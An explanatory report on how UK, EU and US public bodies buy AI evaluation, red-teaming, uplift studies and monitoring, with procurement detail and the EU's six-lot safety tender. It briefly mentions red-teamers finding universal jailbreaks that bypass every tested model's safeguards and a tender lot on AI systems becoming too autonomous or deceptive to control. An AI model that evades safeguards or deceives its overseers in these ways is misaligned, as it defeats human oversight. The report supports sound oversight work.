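# How public bodies commission technical work to oversee general-purpose AI models

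## What public bodies buy, and why they buy it

In August 2025 the UK government signed a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, needed participants for about 20 experiments on how much AI helps people with particular tasks, with around 200 people in each. AISI was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which published the award (DSIT, 2025).

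Governments that oversee the most capable AI models get much of their technical work from companies, universities and non-profit research groups, which estimate risks, test models, watch for new dangers and write software. The public body pays for the findings and remains responsible for what it does about them.

Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI models, a term from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The definition that accompanies *Article 92* of the Act covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT qualify because they can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, while a program that only reads chest X-rays does not. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market.

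The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models that carry systemic risk. This risk arises specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and it can spread at scale from a model into the products that companies build on it. It significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's wide reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen would pose a systemic risk, unlike a shop's chatbot that promises one customer the wrong refund.

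### Four kinds of work

Much of what a public body wants to know begins with a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to break into small firms' computers, that 1 in 100 succeeds without AI and 3 in 100 succeed with it, and that each break-in costs the victim €1 million. If all of them use AI, it accounts for 20 extra break-ins and €20 million of damage a year. The hard part of risk modelling, the first kind of work that public bodies buy, is choosing the right steps and finding numbers that an expert on the other side of the argument would accept.

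Evaluation is the most common kind of work in AISI's published contracts. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might set a model fifty hacking exercises on a closed network and count how many it solves. AISI has bought such work in bulk. In one £5 million contract, DSIT sought a partner for research and evaluations to inform decision-makers about AI security risks and ways to reduce them.

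Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as hostile users and try to make a model do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Among other things, they look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the model's safety rules. The time they need to find one is a rough measure of how good the safeguards are. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that AISI's red-teamers at first needed only minutes and later needed longer, although every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way.

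Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. A model may fail a hacking exercise when it gets one plain instruction and a single try, then solve the same exercise once the testers let it run code, look at the errors and start again. Further training can draw out more ability. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

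In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, set both the same task, and compare the results. Such a study would supply the figures of 1 in 100 and 3 in 100 in the invented case above. DSIT (2025) bought a series of these studies on cyber threats, with participants of varying skill, in a contract worth £692,955. Researchers have not yet settled how best to run them. The US standards agency NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI).

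Evaluation tests a model at one moment, usually around its release. Monitoring, the third kind of work, follows later incidents, new uses, and changes in who relies on AI and for what. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, an entry on a website that tracks public contracts, lists one example, a £348,959 contract with RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute. AISI wanted methods for identifying and monitoring the risks that arise as operators build AI into critical national infrastructure, such as power and water, so that departments and regulators could prepare.

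The last kind is software and other infrastructure, which much of the testing requires. Testers need cyber ranges, which are closed networks where a model can attack machines without harming anyone, and agent frameworks, which are software that lets a model work through a task in steps and use tools. DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025), an invitation to a networking event in London, lists both among the things AISI hoped to find suppliers for. A public body's own staff can also build such tools, as AISI's did with Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes now use.

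A single purchase often covers more than one of these kinds. Prolific supplies people for evaluations and also infrastructure, in the form of a platform for communicating with them. A notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's site for larger contracts, described a planned £19.5 million purchase of research services. It invited suppliers of evaluations, research, testing, code and human studies in nine fields, from chemistry and biology to criminology and persuasion.

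### The language of purchasing

A tender is a public call for bids, though the word can also mean a bid made in reply. The buyer may divide a tender into lots, which suppliers bid for and win separately. The European Commission split its €9.08 million tender for AI safety assistance into six lots, so that a group strong in biology could bid without also being strong in cyber security. A supplier that wins and is paid to do the work is called the contractor.

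Governments keep standing arrangements with suppliers who have already registered and passed basic checks, so a buyer does not have to start each purchase from scratch. A contract under such an arrangement is called a call-off, and it usually follows a short competition among the registered suppliers. DSIT bought its cyber uplift studies this way.

In a direct award, the buyer gives the contract to one supplier without competition, for a reason the law allows, such as that nobody else can do the work. AISI used one in its first months, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024), a government site, records a direct award of £293,151 for cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice over about twelve weeks.

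### Three buyers and what each can compel

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It is the only one of the three main buyers that can force a developer to cooperate. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. The Office monitors whether developers comply (Article 89) and can demand documents and information (Article 91). If the information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives (Article 92).

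*Article 92* allows the European Commission to request access to a model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. Winning a tender does not make a contractor one of these experts, because the Commission selects them under separate rules and criteria.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier drew attention to these powers in September 2026 after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The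 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Office started with a low-level measure, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes these requests as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

AISI has none of these powers. It is a research organisation, not a regulator, and it sees models before release because developers agree to show them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that AISI regained access after 17 days. The minister for AI confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps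 up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest models by 12 October. AISI had no legal means of stopping another government's request from interrupting its work, and the law had not changed by the time its access returned.

British politicians disagree about whether to change this. In October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes the addition, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their products and require developers to test their models. It could apply to a developer whose model an energy company or data centre relies on. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed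 the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued in a BBC interview, reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone. As of early December 2026, AISI still depends on developers' consent for access to their models.

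Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does the same. By November 2026 it had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It relies on "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*) and concentrates on national security risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

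A presidential order asks but does not require companies to let the government see powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration settled the voluntary framework for testing these models in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and as of early November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

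The AI Office can demand access to a model but may still lack the people to test it properly, and a contract can help with the staffing. AISI has a strong technical staff but no legal right to access models. A contract can't provide that right, because a contractor working for AISI has no more right to demand access from a developer than AISI does.

### Reasons for buying, and reasons against

Public bodies most often buy technical work because few people can do it. Designing a good test of whether a model helps with virology requires an understanding of both virology and language models, and the same public body may need equally rare combinations of expertise for hacking, persuasion and criminology. DSIT gave this reason for its cyber uplift contract, saying it wanted a supplier's "expertise and capacity". A public body may also hire another organisation to find the specialists. AISI explained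 in DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) that it needed another organisation to find, contract and pay the contributors to the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by outside specialists.

Pay makes the shortage worse, because public bodies and AI developers often want the same specialists and developers can offer more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that AISI has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector. Lower pay still limits how many people a government can expect to attract. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before its powers took effect. A contract lets a public body pay a market price for a few months of someone's time without changing its salary scales.

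Buying can also be fast, depending on the route. AISI's direct award for cyber evaluation had a closing date of 15 January 2024, and work began on 1 February. The call-off for cyber uplift studies took five months from its closing date to its start. Two contracts are too few to give a typical time for either route, but competition takes time, which gives a public body in a hurry a reason to skip it.

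Public bodies also pay for access to facilities. A study of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology needs a laboratory with safety approvals and supervisors. Some cyber tests need secure networks, and some results are too sensitive for an ordinary office. It makes little sense for a public body to build all this for a handful of studies when a university or a defence contractor already has it. Outsourcing also suits intermittent work. AISI needs several hundred participants only while a study is running, whereas a recruitment company can spread its costs over many clients.

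However, there are familiar objections to outsourcing. A public body that has relied on one contractor's tests for several years may find it hard to change supplier or do without one, and the contractor will know this when they next negotiate the price. Quality is also hard to control, because an official who could not have run a test may struggle to tell whether it was thorough. Elicitation makes this harder, since a reassuring result can look the same on paper whether or not the testers tried hard to draw out the model's capabilities. Finally, people who build a test learn a great deal that never reaches the final report, such as which approaches failed and which results they only half trust, and the contractor's staff take that knowledge with them when the contract ends.

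## How contracts are advertised, scored and awarded

A public body can reduce its dependence on one contractor by making several compete. The steps for buying a study of AI and biology are much the same as those for buying office furniture. The buyer talks to possible suppliers, writes a specification, chooses a procedure, scores the bids, signs a contract and publishes an award notice. DSIT's notices for AISI cover all these steps, and they also record long delays and several contracts that DSIT awarded without competition.

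### Early talks with suppliers

In January 2025 DSIT told suppliers that it was considering a framework for "Frontier AI Research Services", a standing arrangement under which AISI could award individual contracts. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) gives an estimate of £19.5 million over three years, including any extensions.

DSIT invited interested companies to an online meeting on 6 February, where they could learn how to sell to AISI and comment on the plan. Bidders would have to meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic standard for cyber security, and be able to protect sensitive official material. DSIT did not want to hear from companies offering AI digital services, deployment, integration or licensing, because the government already had other ways to buy these.

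The industry day followed on 19 March. DSIT listed five skills that AISI was looking for:

- developing evaluations
- running studies with human participants
- building infrastructure such as cyber ranges
- elicitation, including through further training of a model
- research on new ways to reduce AI risks, such as better safeguards

The same four kinds of company were not welcome. AISI allocated tickets based on evidence of expertise, and each applicant had 250 words to describe its work.

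Early talks help a buyer find out what the market can supply before committing to a specification. They can also favour the companies that take part, because they meet the people who will write the specification and perhaps mark the bids. DSIT tried to limit this advantage by describing the industry day as networking only, saying attendance would not count towards qualifying for any contract, and leaving later competitions open to companies that did not attend.

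DSIT expected to publish the tender for the framework on 1 May 2025, but had warned suppliers that January that it was not obliged to go ahead. Searches up to December 2026 found no record of a tender or an award, so DSIT may have dropped the plan, delayed it or carried it out under another name. In the summer of 2025, AISI was still buying research through an older, more general list of AI suppliers.

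### The specification and the choice of procedure

The specification sets out the work that bidders must offer to do. In 2024 AISI wanted help testing what models can do in chemistry and biology. According to the award notice, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the supplier would write questions or tasks with marking schemes, have human experts attempt the same tasks for comparison, and provide experts to grade answers. AISI would give detailed guidance on each item. A buyer needs to know a good deal about testing to write such a specification, and bidders may still know more. DSIT therefore accepted "variants", bids that propose a different way of meeting the need.

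DSIT advertised its *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* contract (2024) through an open procedure, in which any supplier can bid and the buyer chooses in a single stage. *The New Procurement Procedures and Direct Awards*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, recommends this procedure for straightforward purchases where the buyer's requirements are clear and no negotiation is needed. Tests of advanced AI often don't fit that description, because researchers may still be working out the best method. Current UK law gives suppliers at least 25 days to bid in most cases. DSIT gave them a month, from 13 August to 13 September.

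The European Commission buys under the EU's Financial Regulation (2024/2509), which covers the EU's own institutions, while member states buy under national law. In its open procedure, which is similar to the British one, the Commission publishes a notice, any eligible supplier may bid by the deadline, and the Commission scores the bids against criteria announced in advance. It used this procedure for its six-lot tender. The regulation also allows the Commission to negotiate with a single supplier without advertising in certain cases, such as when competition is absent for technical reasons.

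At least seven of AISI's contracts have instead been call-offs. Several went through RM6200, a "dynamic purchasing system" for AI. Unlike a traditional framework, such a system is open to new suppliers at any time. The Government Commercial Agency (GCA), which buys on behalf of the whole public sector, runs RM6200 and has extended it to February 2029.

GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains how to use the system. The buyer selects filters that describe what it needs, and the system lists the suppliers that match all of them. The buyer then sends these suppliers its specification and scoring criteria and invites them to bid. The list is valid for only two working days, because new suppliers may join and leaving out an eligible one could break procurement rules.

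RM6200 serves the whole public sector, including hospitals that want software for reading medical scans, so its filters are broad. DSIT's published order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), shows that it chose the categories "AI Discovery, AI Applications, Data and Analytics" when it used RM6200 to buy tests of models' hacking ability. Those categories don't separate companies that can design a hacking test from companies that build dashboards, so buyers have to do that through the specification and scoring. With its own framework, AISI could have done some of this sorting in advance.

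Public bodies also do not have to advertise a call-off publicly, so a university group with the right skills may never hear of a competition if it has not registered as an AI supplier.

### Scoring the bids

In July 2025 Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of an American non-profit research group, became AISI's partner for research and evaluations on cyber attacks and on models' ability to act autonomously. The competition, a call-off through RM6200, attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives the weights as 70% for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value. Social value means benefits a bidder offers beyond the work itself, such as apprenticeships or lower carbon emissions.

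The notice does not include the formula that turned prices into scores. A common method divides the lowest price by the bidder's price, so the cheapest bid gets full marks and one twice the price gets half. The following example applies that method and DSIT's weights to two invented bids, each marked out of 100 for quality and social value.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £2.4 million | £1.8 million |
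| Quality mark | 85 | 75 |
| Social value mark | 60 | 70 |
| Price mark | 1.8 ÷ 2.4 = 75 out of 100 | 100 |
| Quality points (70%) | 59.5 | 52.5 |
| Price points (20%) | 15 | 20 |
| Social value points (10%) | 6 | 7 |
| **Total** | **80.5** | **79.5** |

Bid A wins even though it costs £600,000, or a third, more than Bid B. It gains seven points on Bid B by scoring ten marks higher on quality, but loses five on price and one on social value. Bid A would win at any price below about £2.57 million. If the buyer moved ten percentage points of weight from quality to price, Bid B would win 82 to 79.5.

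Weights like these make sense when a poor test could mislead a government about a dangerous model. Saving £600,000 is not worthwhile if the cheaper contractor misses an ability that a better one would have found. But these weights also make the result depend heavily on the people who mark the proposals. If the assessors had given Bid A 83 for quality instead of 85, it would have lost. They must judge from a written proposal how well a team will design tests, and two competent readers could easily differ by two marks.

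### The award notice and changes to the contract

DSIT published the Rethink Priorities UK award two days after signing the contract. It had invited bids through RM6200 without a public advertisement, which the notice's standard form describes as the award of a contract "without prior publication of a call for competition". DSIT used the same wording in notices for contracts that had no competition, so a reader has to check the explanation below it and the number of bids to tell whether suppliers competed.

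The notice also gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million for the contract and a total value of £5 million. It lists no options to extend and gives no reason for the increase, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the extra £2.5 million pays for more work, a longer contract or a higher price.

Other notices appeared too late to help anyone follow the work. In October 2024 DSIT hired the firm Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which AISI hoped would "massively increase" its stock of tests. DSIT (2025) published the award in October 2025, six months after the contract had ended. Some notices are also hard to find because they are poorly labelled. On Find a Tender, the notice for AISI's £5 million human-studies contract is titled "5000000".

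A slow purchase can leave a supplier unsure whether it will be able to finish the work, as happened with the contract for hacking tests that DSIT awarded to Rethink Priorities in December 2024. In these "capture the flag" tests, a model must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Bids closed on 22 August, according to what appears to be the matching award notice from DSIT (2025), but the contract did not start until 3 December, and the two sides signed it nine days later. The four-month contract would therefore run past the end of the government's financial year on 31 March, and DSIT had not yet confirmed its budget for the following year. Citing "unforeseen delays in contracting", DSIT added a clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March with a month's notice.

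The order form allows for two more months after the first four. It estimates charges of £817,500, while the award notice gives a value of £545,000. The larger figure is exactly one and a half times the smaller, so it probably covers six months and the smaller one four. The notice gives an end date of 30 September 2025, almost four months after the one in the order form.

Extensions are useful in research, where nobody knows in advance exactly how long the work will take. DSIT's chemistry and biology contract ran for a year and could be extended by six months if both sides agreed. DSIT said so in the original advertisement, so every bidder could take the possible extension into account. Other bidders cannot do this if the buyer and contractor agree an increase later.

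### Awards without competition

In its early days AISI often bought from a single supplier. When its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, needed evaluations of models' cyber abilities in September 2023, DSIT gave the security company Trail of Bits a £406,100 contract. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) cites regulation 32 of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which allowed a direct award where "competition is absent for technical reasons". DSIT used the same ground in February 2024 for a £155,012 contract with Rethink Priorities to create sets of test tasks. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024) states that only Rethink Priorities could supply the service "owing to technical reasons", but does not explain them.

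That may have been true at the time. Very few organisations were writing such tests in early 2024, and a government that wanted them within weeks had little choice. But less than a year and a half later, 17 other organisations bid against Rethink Priorities UK for related work. The field had grown by then and the later contract was much larger, so the comparison does not prove that DSIT was wrong in 2024. It does suggest that claims that only one supplier can do the work go out of date quickly in this field and need checking before each new award. According to Find a Tender, DSIT made the same claim in October 2025 for a £63,543 review of AISI's risk assessment methods.

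A direct award can also grow without rivals having a chance to bid. AISI awarded a cyber evaluation contract directly to the AI security company Pattern Labs, and DSIT (2024) first valued it at £195,434. In April 2024, two months after work began, DSIT extended the contract and raised its value by exactly half, to £293,151.

The law has since changed. Lexis+'s *Practical guidance on direct awards under the Procurement Act 2023* dates the main provisions of the new Act to 24 February 2025, with the old rules still governing purchases that began earlier. Competition is the default under the Act, which lists the exceptions in a schedule. Among those that Osborne Clarke's *Direct awards get post-pandemic overhaul under the new UK Procurement Act* describes, three could plausibly apply to AI testing:

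- Only one supplier can do the work, for technical reasons or because it holds exclusive rights, and there is no reasonable alternative.
- The buyer wants a prototype or a new kind of service on a limited scale.
- The need is extremely urgent and the urgency is unavoidable.

The Act also requires more openness. Before making a direct award, the buyer must publish a transparency notice. According to the government's *Guidance* on direct awards, this gives interested parties a chance to consider the justification. The buyer next publishes an award notice and then generally has to wait eight working days before signing the contract, which gives a rival time to object, according to Freshfields' *The Procurement Act 2023*.

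The wait matters more than the transparency notice, because the Act sets no minimum gap between the transparency notice and the award notice. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a transparency notice for a new centre that will develop tools for testing AI, appeared at 10:39 am on 7 January. DSIT published the award notice at 11:10 am, which left competitors 31 minutes to challenge the decision beforehand.

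Public bodies sometimes go back to a supplier because it is already doing the work. In June 2026 DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its security and programme support for AISI, explaining that the work required "immediate continuity". A new supplier would have needed time to take over. This argument gets stronger the longer a contractor stays, and a buyer can avoid relying on it only by planning the next competition well before the current contract ends.

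Under the Act, a buyer can keep a good supplier without claiming that it is the only one able to do the work. A government note, *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards*, explains that a buyer may directly award similar work to the same supplier for up to five years after a competition. The buyer must have announced this intention in the original tender documents, and the first contract cannot be a call-off from a framework. An open competition takes longer at the start but can make later purchases quicker.

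### The exemption for research

The *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) exempts a contract for research and development services from most of these rules if the buyer intends the work to benefit the public and the contract includes no goods or building works. The Act's definition of research and development covers basic research, research for a particular objective, developing new or much improved products and services, and making and testing prototypes. It excludes producing tools for manufacture and developing industrial processes.

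Much of AISI's work seems to fit the exemption. A study of how far AI helps novices with a laboratory task is research for a particular objective, and its intended benefit is public safety. The exemption would not cover the same study if the contractor also had to sell AISI laboratory equipment. According to the government's *Guidance* on exempted contracts, a mixed contract can lose the exemption if its main purpose is something else that the buyer could reasonably have bought separately. A contract for a recruitment platform with a little research attached would probably not be exempt.

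None of the AISI notices discussed here relies on the exemption. According to an entry on Stotles, DSIT has used it for a programme of AI tutoring tools with up to eight contracts, and still chose to hold a competition. A buyer using the exemption can hold a competition or design another process, such as one that lets it discuss methods with several research groups before choosing.

A separate exemption lets a public body keep a contract outside the rules in the interests of national security. The Act does not define national security. The *Guidance* gives cyber security as one possible aspect, and strongly advises buyers to record their reasons for using the exemption in writing. AISI's most sensitive tests could qualify, so its published notices may not show everything it buys.

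### Speed and competition

Slow purchasing is a problem in this field because developers may release several new models in the time it takes to choose a contractor, and tests that were hard for models when AISI wrote the specification may be easy by the time the work begins. The table compares eight of AISI's purchases, including two call-offs with short timetables: RAND Europe's study of AI in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026) and work by the AI company Faculty on how attackers might get round models' safeguards (DSIT, 2024).

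| Work and contractor | Procedure | Bids | Days from bid deadline to award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation, Pattern Labs | Direct award | No competition | 0 |
| Evaluation fund, Smarter Society | Call-off | Not given | 12 |
| Critical infrastructure, RAND Europe | Call-off | Not given | 14 |
| Attacks on safeguards, Faculty | Call-off | Not given | 30 |
| Hacking tests, Rethink Priorities | Call-off | Not given | 103 |
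| Chemistry and biology, Deloitte | Open procedure | 3 | 150 (to signing) |
| Cyber and autonomy, Rethink Priorities UK | Call-off | 18 | Not given |
| Human participants, Prolific | Call-off | 2 | Not given |

The direct award was the fastest, but two of the call-offs took only two weeks. DSIT awarded the £2.3 million Smarter Society contract 12 days after bids closed, and work began the same day. Pattern Labs, which had no competitors, took longer to start. A buyer in a hurry can therefore sometimes still hold a competition, at least when it has a list of registered suppliers and staff ready to read the bids.

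Most of the delay in the slow purchases came after the bids had arrived. Suppliers had 31 days to bid for the chemistry and biology contract, and DSIT then took 150 days to sign it. It had asked bidders to keep their offers open for three months, but signed almost two months after that period ended. Shortening the time for bids would have saved a week at most under today's 25-day minimum. Faster marking, budget approval and contract drafting could have saved far more without a change in the law.

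Wider advertising did not bring more bidders. Anyone could bid for the chemistry and biology work, yet only three did, while the cyber and autonomy contract drew 18 bidders from a restricted list. The amount of money probably matters, as does the number of organisations able to do the work. Deloitte planned to pass 9% of its contract to subcontractors for laboratory studies, which few AI companies are equipped to do. The human-studies contract attracted only two bids despite being worth £5 million, and it required a supplier able to recruit thousands of participants. The industry day may have attracted more suppliers to the cyber contract, but this cannot be tested from the notices.

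Seventeen of the 18 bidders lost. If each spent ten working days on its proposal, together they spent 170 days of skilled work on losing bids, in a field short of skilled people. DSIT does not pay for this time. The loss affects small research groups most, and some may stop bidding if they lose too often.

A full competition for a small, urgent piece of work can easily cost more than it saves. A direct award is much harder to justify for a contract worth millions or for a second contract with the same supplier. AISI's dealings with Rethink Priorities followed a sensible order: a direct award of £155,012, then a competition for a contract of at least £545,000, then a competition for one worth £5 million. By the last competition, Rethink Priorities had spent months learning what AISI wanted, an advantage that cannot be measured from the published weights.

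## The European Commission's six-lot tender

In 2025 the European Commission held a single open competition for work on five kinds of risk and for software to test AI agents, whereas DSIT has bought AISI's technical work one contract at a time. The Commission's tender, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, was worth €9,080,000. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025).

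In its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission sought contractors to help the AI Office use its powers to monitor developers, evaluate models and order changes or restrictions. The contractors would mainly assess the risks that general-purpose models pose across the EU. Their evidence may therefore lead to a model's withdrawal, though only the Commission can order it.

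### The lots and their winners

Five of the six lots each cover one kind of systemic risk:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** models could help people make or use these weapons.
- **Cyber offence:** models could find security holes or help attackers break into computers.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems could become too autonomous or deceptive for people to control.
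- **Harmful manipulation:** models could persuade or deceive people in ways that harm them.
- **Sociotechnical risks:** widespread use of models could lead to discrimination, threats to free speech or damage to health.

The first four lots match risks that the Commission named just before its enforcement powers took effect (Fortune, 2026). The fifth is much broader and reflects the part of the Act's definition of systemic risk that covers fundamental rights and society as a whole.

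The sixth lot covers software, cloud computing support and methods for testing AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent might search the web, run a program and then change its plan based on what it found. The European Commission cites this lot in its published answers to questions about the Act as an example of how the AI Office is preparing for risks from agents.

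*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives a budget for each lot. SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The six budgets add up to the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. They were set before the competition, so the winners may have bid less.

| Lot | Budget | Lead contractor | Partners and subcontractors | Duration |
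|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI | Partners: SecureBio, SaferAI. Subcontractors: GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp | Three years |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Not found | Subcontractor: FAR.AI | Not found |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Probably Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford | January 2026 to end of 2028 |
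| 6. Interface for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not found | Not found | Not found |

FAR.AI is a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), explains how the consortium divides the work. FAR.AI brings experience of red-teaming, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI works on risk modelling. Among the subcontractors, GovAI will help model threats, Nemesys Insights will contribute expertise on the weapons themselves, and Equistamp will do the engineering for the tests.

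SecureBio had already won a contract for biological tests from CAISI, the American testing body. SecureBio (2026) describes the Commission's contract as its second major government award of this kind. The Commission benefits from that experience, but two governments now depend on the same group to identify ways AI could help someone cause an outbreak, and both may miss any that SecureBio overlooks.

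Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) announced the sociotechnical work. The firm lists its collaborators but does not say explicitly who leads them. It also helped the AI Office prepare the first Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers on meeting the Act's requirements, and will have learned a good deal from that work about what the Office wants.

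Searches up to December 2026 found no winner for the cyber offence, loss of control or agent interface lots. FAR.AI is doing red-teaming for the harmful manipulation lot but does not name the lead contractor. Some winners may have chosen not to publicise their work, and the Commission may have received no acceptable bid for one or more lots. The four lots without a known lead account for €6.08 million, two thirds of the budget. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether a contractor also works for a developer whose models it may have to test.

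### Six connected tasks

The notice lists six tasks that the five risk lots share, although the tasks' scope varies by lot. The earlier invented case, in which 1,000 people a year try to break into small firms' computers, helps to explain them. Without AI, 1 in 100 succeeds, and each break-in costs the victim €1 million.

**Workshops.** The contractor and the AI Office hold several workshops to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios, and thresholds at which the Office should respond. Suppose they decide that €10 million of extra damage a year is serious enough for a response. Ten extra break-ins would cause that much damage. This would happen if all the attackers used AI and their success rate rose from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. The people writing the tests then know to measure whether a new model makes attackers twice as likely to succeed.

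**Private tests.** The contractor next develops tests that only the Commission holds. These should cover the steps where AI could make the most difference, such as finding a weakness in a firm's login page. Developers cannot train their models on questions they haven't seen, so a high score is more likely to reflect ability than memorization.

The contractor also adapts tests that other researchers have published. This costs less than writing new ones, and the AI Office can compare the results with those that developers report. But the original researchers wrote these tests for their own purposes. If a model solves 60% of a public set of hacking exercises, the contractor still has to work out what that means for an attacker's chance of breaking into a small firm.

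**A standard procedure and report template.** Two teams can get very different results from the same model. A model with a 20% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A standard procedure can fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the amount of elicitation. A report template makes testers record these choices, so that the AI Office can compare this year's model with next year's.

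The AI Office can order more complex work on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies. These cost more than automated tests, so it makes sense to save them for models that come close to a threshold. In the example, automated tests might suggest that a model makes attackers between one and a half and three times as likely to succeed. The threshold lies inside that range, so an uplift study could help determine whether the model has crossed it.

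Contractors regularly brief the AI Office on new models, sources of risk, elicitation techniques, safeguards and incidents. A briefing can show that earlier work needs revising. If researchers find a way to get much higher scores from existing models, last year's results are too low and the Office can ask for new tests. If criminals use a method that the risk model left out, the contractor can add it at the next workshop.

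Mistakes also pass from one task to the next. Suppose the workshop overestimated how often attackers succeed without AI, and the true rate is only 1 in 200. A model that doubles this rate causes five extra break-ins and €5 million of damage, half the amount that was supposed to trigger a response. The AI Office would react too early even if every test worked perfectly. If the workshop had underestimated the rate, the Office would react too late.

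The known contractors' plans follow these tasks fairly closely. SecureBio will bring existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones for threats the existing tests do not cover. It will also check the quality of tests and give some to human experts for comparison. Using its own virology test saves time, but gives SecureBio an interest in the Commission relying on it. The AI Office should therefore have someone else compare that test with the alternatives.

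Technopolis Group describes a similar plan for sociotechnical risks, with a risk-modelling approach, regular reports and evaluations when the Office needs them. It will also design a "technical compliance toolkit", which its announcement does not explain. Thresholds will probably be harder to set for these risks than for hacking or weapons. Discrimination, for example, may consist of millions of slightly unfair answers, none serious enough to count as an incident, and people disagree about how much unfairness should trigger a response.

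The agent interface should support all this work by giving testers a common way to run models through long tasks. Its contractor can start from AISI's Inspect software, which is free. A common interface would also let the AI Office rerun a test without asking the contractor that wrote it.

### From the first notice to the end of 2028

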